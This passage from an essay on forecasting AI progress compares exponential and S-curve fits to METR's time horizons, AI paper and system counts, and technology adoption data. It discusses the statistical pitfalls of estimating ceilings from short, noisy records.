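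### Shorter horizons in real work

None of these curves applies directly to ordinary work. Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard, and that nobody has comparable data for 95% or 99% reliability. METR agrees that it can't measure a 99% horizon well, but finds that the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate to the 50% one. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human completion times come from a small, unrepresentative group, and that the tasks involve no other people and rarely have consequences for mistakes.

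The November update includes work that is harder to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, citing MIT Technology Review). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Naam compares the benchmark with records from inside AI companies. He estimates that the longest research tasks AI completes with 80% success take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those projections imply.

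A rough calculation for 50% success gives a less pessimistic picture. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports these success rates for its agents:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Applying METR's formula to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon doubled every five months, only slightly slower than on METR's tasks, though it is far shorter. The March figure extrapolates to tasks shorter than any in the table, and two dates are too few to determine the shape of a curve. If workplace horizons are shorter than benchmark horizons but grow at about the same rate, the same exponential could describe both, with a delay for the workplace. That delay will keep getting longer if Naam is right that the growth rates also differ.

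## Contests between curves: AI research output and other technologies

The dispute over METR's time horizons concerned seven years of data on one measure. Two papers from 2025 covered the whole field of AI over several decades. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) found exponential growth at roughly constant rates. But *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) concluded that AI advances in a series of S-curves, and that the current one will flatten between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough.

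### Exponential growth in papers, patents and test results

Douglas and Verstyuk collected six series: AI papers per year, AI patents per year, scores on a language test, scores on an image-recognition test, the Swedish chess ratings, and their own index, which combines the best results on 8,858 task-dataset pairs. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years. The index doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, as did chess performance when Elo ratings are treated as logarithms of performance. Computing resources doubled roughly every two years.

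The index can keep rising even though every test in it has a ceiling, because new tests enter as old ones saturate. Because the index multiplies successive improvements together, it grows exponentially if researchers beat records by a constant average percentage at a steady pace.

Douglas and Verstyuk didn't fit an exponential curve to any of this. They used a formula from economics,

Y = A·K^0.2·L^0.8,

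where Y is research output, K is the stock of computing power and L is the number of people in relevant jobs. The exponents come from American industry statistics, in which pay accounts for about 80% of the value that research firms add. That leaves one free parameter per series, A, which only moves the curve up or down. If computing power doubles every two years and the workforce stays the same size, output grows by a factor of 2^0.2 every two years and therefore doubles every ten.

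The share of variation that the formula explained ranged from 66% for image recognition to 93% for patents. Douglas and Verstyuk did not fit a logistic curve or hold out data to test the formula. As in the research-input model for algorithmic efficiency, output grows exponentially because the inputs do, so their result gives no reason to expect the same growth if the inputs grow more slowly.

The formula also doesn't explain why the index grew more than three times as fast as the number of papers. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that AI took a growing share of all computing. They cite the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia, which rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. AI's share of computing can't exceed 100%, so this source of growth must eventually run out.

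### A sum of logistic curves

Jin and colleagues used the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023, a count published by the website Our World in Data. They describe AI's history as three waves and give each wave its own logistic curve:

N(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ/(1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ)).

Here aᵢ is the ceiling of wave i, mᵢ is its inflection point and wᵢ sets how long the wave takes. They compared this sum with other curves, including the log-periodic power law, a formula that analysts of financial bubbles use for growth that oscillates as it speeds up towards a critical date. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) falls as the fit gets closer and rises with each extra parameter, so a lower value is better.

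| Curve | Free parameters | R² | AIC | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three logistics | 9 | 0.9996 | 168.6 | 3% |
| Log-periodic power law | – | 0.9995 | 168.9 | 15% |
| Single logistic | 3 | 0.985 | 371.1 | 50% |
| Exponential | 1 | 0.945 | 443.7 | 35% |

The parameter counts are inferred from two error statistics that Jin and colleagues report. Both statistics depend on the number of parameters, and they agree only with these counts. An exponential normally has two free parameters, a starting level and a growth rate. With only one, it was unlikely to fit well.

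Jin and colleagues say the poor result for the exponential strongly refutes the view that AI will keep growing exponentially. But the single logistic beats the exponential only on measures that use squared errors in the number of systems, and those measures depend mostly on the latest years. The exponential has a lower average percentage error. The choice between minutes and logarithms had a similar effect on METR's series.

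The high R² values are weak evidence for any particular curve, because a cumulative count can never fall and almost any smooth rising curve follows it closely. The near-tie in AIC between the first two rows is another reason for caution, since one curve is designed for accelerating growth and the other levels off.

The fitted parameters also imply inconsistent long-run totals. Jin and colleagues fitted separate curves to the numbers of systems from universities, from companies and from collaborations between the two. For 2023, the three fits add up to 768 systems, almost the same as the 771 from the fit to the total. In the long run they add up to about 1,255, while the fit to the total levels off at about 1,743, which is 39% higher.

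To check their conclusions, Jin and colleagues fitted a logistic to the cumulative number of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv from 2008 to 2023. Its inflection point is in late 2024, close to the one for notable systems. They call this cross-validation, but both datasets end in 2023 and they used every year for fitting, so they did not test a forecast against data held back from the fit. The curve for papers also implies that the number of new AI papers per year will fall by about 90% between 2024 and 2036, because a cumulative total levels off only if new additions nearly stop.

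Both studies measure activity at least as much as quality. A year with twice as many papers or notable systems doesn't necessarily bring twice as much improvement in algorithms. The counts also depend on the database. Early in the logistic curve fitted to arXiv, the number of papers doubles about every two years, compared with every ten years in the database that Douglas and Verstyuk used. Part of arXiv's faster growth may come from researchers who started posting preprints during those years.

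### How stacked logistics imitate an exponential

The theorem of Ge and colleagues concerned a product of logistic curves. A sum can imitate an exponential too, provided that each curve has a higher ceiling than the last. Suppose a new technique arrives every D years, grows at an initial rate r, and has a ceiling b times as high as the previous one. The total is

f(t) = Σ bⁱ/(1 + exp(−r(t − iD))),

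with one term for each whole number i. Replacing t with t + D turns each term into b times the term before it, so

f(t + D) = b·f(t).

The total grows by a factor of b every D years, exactly as an exponential with growth rate (ln b)/D would, and it wobbles in between. (The sum is finite only if r is greater than this long-run growth rate.)

If a new technique arrives every ten years with four times the ceiling of the last, and r = 0.5, the total stays within about 6% of an exponential that doubles every five years, even though each technique saturates.

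If one of these techniques is the last, the total at its inflection point is only 3% lower than it would have been with successors on the way. The shortfall grows to 8% two and a half years after the inflection point and 20% five years after it. For several years, ordinary measurement error could hide whether progress was ending or continuing.

A sum of logistics can therefore fit steady exponential growth, growth in waves or growth that is about to stop. Whether growth continues depends on the height and date of the next wave, and past data reveal little about either. In the fit by Jin and colleagues, the three ceilings are about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. The second is about 4 times the first and the third is about 26 times the second, so nobody could have predicted the third from the first two.

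### Forecasts on held-out data

Out-of-sample tests are a better guide than closeness of fit. In *Forecasting with growth curves*, Meade and Islam (1995) fitted 17 growth models to 20 years of each of 25 series on the spread of telephones in 15 countries, then forecast the last 10 or 11 years. The simple logistic, a variant called the local logistic and the Gompertz curve did significantly better than more flexible models such as the extended logistic and the flexible logistic.

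Bewley and Fiebig (1988), in *A flexible logistic growth model with applications in telecommunications*, designed FLOG with four parameters so that its inflection point could be at any height. They acknowledged that extra parameters always improve the fit to past data. The telephone forecasts show that a better fit doesn't guarantee a better forecast, because with only twenty yearly observations, a flexible curve can end up fitting noise.

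In *Beyond S-curves*, Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) compared S-curves with ARIMA, a standard statistical method. Their version of ARIMA predicts each value from the previous value and the previous forecast error. They used the monthly number of papers in 148 arXiv subject categories. For each category, they made one three-year forecast from the first third of the record and another from the first two thirds. They also tested a neural network on a small subset of the categories and reported separate results for that subset.

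| Forecasts | S-curve: median error | S-curve: mean error | ARIMA: median error | ARIMA: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 36% | 985% | 38% | 50% |
| Subset, from first third | 43% | 5,876% | 52% | 60% |
| Subset, from first two thirds | 23% | 35% | 27% | 50% |

The enormous mean errors come from a few young fields that had hardly grown. An S-curve must contain a period of rapid growth, and the fitting procedure placed it just after the last observation, where there were no data to rule it out. Glavackij and colleagues recommend ARIMA over S-curves for this reason. But with two thirds of the record available, the S-curve had smaller errors than ARIMA by both measures, so their results support a narrower conclusion. The neural network did best on young fields, with a mean error of 43%.

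### Ceilings estimated too early

A fitted S-curve can also go wrong in the opposite direction, by levelling off too soon. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, tested this on simulated data with a known ceiling. He generated 10,000 noisy logistic series of 50 points each, cut them off at various stages and estimated the ceiling from what remained. These are the results when the visible part reached only 5% of the true ceiling:

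| Fitting method | Median estimate of the ceiling | Middle half of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Regression matched to the type of noise | 40% of the true value | 20% to 55% |
| Non-linear least squares on the raw values | 70% of the true value | 20% to 2,000% |

The downward bias in the median estimate persisted until 30–40% of the curve was visible. It also appeared with Gompertz curves and with other kinds of noise. With non-linear least squares, a few extreme estimates pulled the mean far above the true ceiling, so a forecaster could also greatly overestimate the ceiling.

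At 5% of the ceiling, the relative growth rate of a logistic has fallen by only 5% from its starting value. The estimate of the ceiling depends on this small slowdown, which noise can easily hide or exaggerate. The growth rate is much easier to estimate, and the matched method estimated it with almost no bias. Forecasts therefore followed the true curve up to about 20% of its ceiling, then fell behind.

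Ge and colleagues fitted their single logistic curve to METR's time horizons by least squares on the raw values, the method in the second row. Later models passed the curve's estimated ceiling within months, as expected if the estimate was too low, but one case can't establish the cause.

Wagenvoort developed a correction that simulates many similar series, measures the average bias and divides it out. In his simulations, it brought the median estimate close to the true ceiling, but it requires knowing what kind of noise the data contain. A forecaster also can't check directly whether 30% of the curve is visible, because that percentage depends on the unknown ceiling. In the fit by Jin and colleagues, the current wave of AI had reached 42% of its ceiling in 2023, but if the true ceiling is twice as high, it had reached only 21%.

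Solar power's growth is still almost indistinguishable from a noisy exponential, so its ceiling is very uncertain. The thesis estimates that solar power has reached between 0.3% and 14% of its eventual level, which means the highest ceiling in that range is almost 50 times the lowest. For wind power, whose growth may have begun to slow, the range is 12% to 63%.

### The shape of 120 adoption curves

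For real data, the thesis turns to a study by Wagenvoort, Dyer, Lafond and Farmer. They collected 1,362 series on the spread of technologies and selected 120 mature ones, from canals to mobile phones. Then they fitted the Bertalanffy–Richards curve, whose growth law is

dQ/dt = kQ(1 − (Q/Q∞)^β).

When β = 1, this is the logistic curve, and as β approaches zero, with k rescaled to compensate, it becomes the Gompertz curve. The single value β = 2/3 worked well for all 120 technologies. After the researchers adjusted for each technology's ceiling, speed and timing, the curve explained 93% of the variation.

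The asymmetry is mild. With β = 2/3, the inflection point is at 46% of the ceiling, compared with 50% for the logistic curve and 13.5% for the Arrhenius curve. A technology that takes ten years to go from 10% to 50% of the ceiling takes about 11 more years to reach 90% and another 13 to reach 99%, far less time than on an Arrhenius curve.

The researchers also made forecasts from the early part of each series, starting when a technology had reached 5% of its ceiling. The typical forecast was within a factor of two of the actual level, even decades ahead, and median errors were lower than the logistic curve's at every horizon. The Gompertz curve did slightly better over short horizons, but its forecasts were too low overall and its uncertainty ranges were far too narrow. None of the models fully captured how adoption proceeds after about 15%.

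These tests weren't entirely out of sample, because the value of β came from the full histories of the same 120 technologies. The sample also included only technologies that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling, so it leaves out failures and may leave out technologies with long tails. On an Arrhenius curve, going from 50% to 80% of the ceiling takes three times as long as going from 10% to 50%, so many technologies on such a path would still be too immature to qualify.

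The thesis reports that an average over many technologies with different speeds and dates looks like a Gompertz curve even if each technology follows a logistic curve. Averaging also lengthened the tail in Zeide's measurements of spruces. An index that pools thousands of AI tests could have a long tail for the same reason, even if no single test has one.

### The missing log-reciprocal curve

None of these contests gives a rank for the Arrhenius curve, which foresters call the log-reciprocal curve. Slides by Meade, hosted by the ITU (the UN telecommunications agency), include it with the logistic and Gompertz curves in a selection of adoption models. Meade counts 29 possible models in the literature and concludes that no single one is best. Meade and Islam did not name the log-reciprocal curve among the models that did especially well or badly on telephones. The thesis compares the Bertalanffy–Richards,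 logistic, Gompertz and Bass models (the last is a standard model of how new products spread). Glavackij and colleagues tested only one type of S-curve.

The known results for the Arrhenius curve still come from forestry, where Lee found that it fitted no better than other curves. The 120 adoption curves are mildly asymmetric, which is indirect evidence against the Arrhenius curve for technologies that spread quickly to nearly everyone who will use them.

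### From adoption to performance

The adoption of technologies such as telephones, canals and mobile phones usually has a ceiling that can be counted or at least estimated. For example, the number of households limits how many households can have a telephone. Adoption slows as fewer people are left without the product. The ceiling can also move. World energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1960, which raises the limit for any single energy source.

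Technological performance usually has no known ceiling. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, report that it usually improves exponentially, at rates from 3% to 65% a year depending on the technology. They attribute this to inventors combining existing ideas into new ones, which can then be combined further. In their model, this process also needs a supply of basic new ideas from science. This is similar to the argument that exponential progress in AI depends on new breakthroughs, though their model is about technology in general.

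The speed of a program and the length of task that an AI system can complete measure performance and are not limited by a fixed population of users, so the value β = 2/3 has no obvious application to them. A percentage score on a benchmark is more like adoption because its ceiling is known, apart from errors in the answer key. But its path depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty and how fast AI systems improve, not on people imitating one another. The adoption results apply more directly to the number of people or companies that use AI.

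The statistical problems carry over more easily. A short, noisy record contains little information about a distant ceiling, whether the data are telephone counts or algorithm speeds. The size of the bias would still depend on the curve, the noise and the number of observations.

The problem is probably worse for the Arrhenius curve, because the forecaster may also have to estimate the start date, which strongly affects the implied ceiling. A simulation like Wagenvoort's, but with Arrhenius curves instead of logistic ones, could measure how much of the record a forecaster needs before the estimated ceiling becomes useful.
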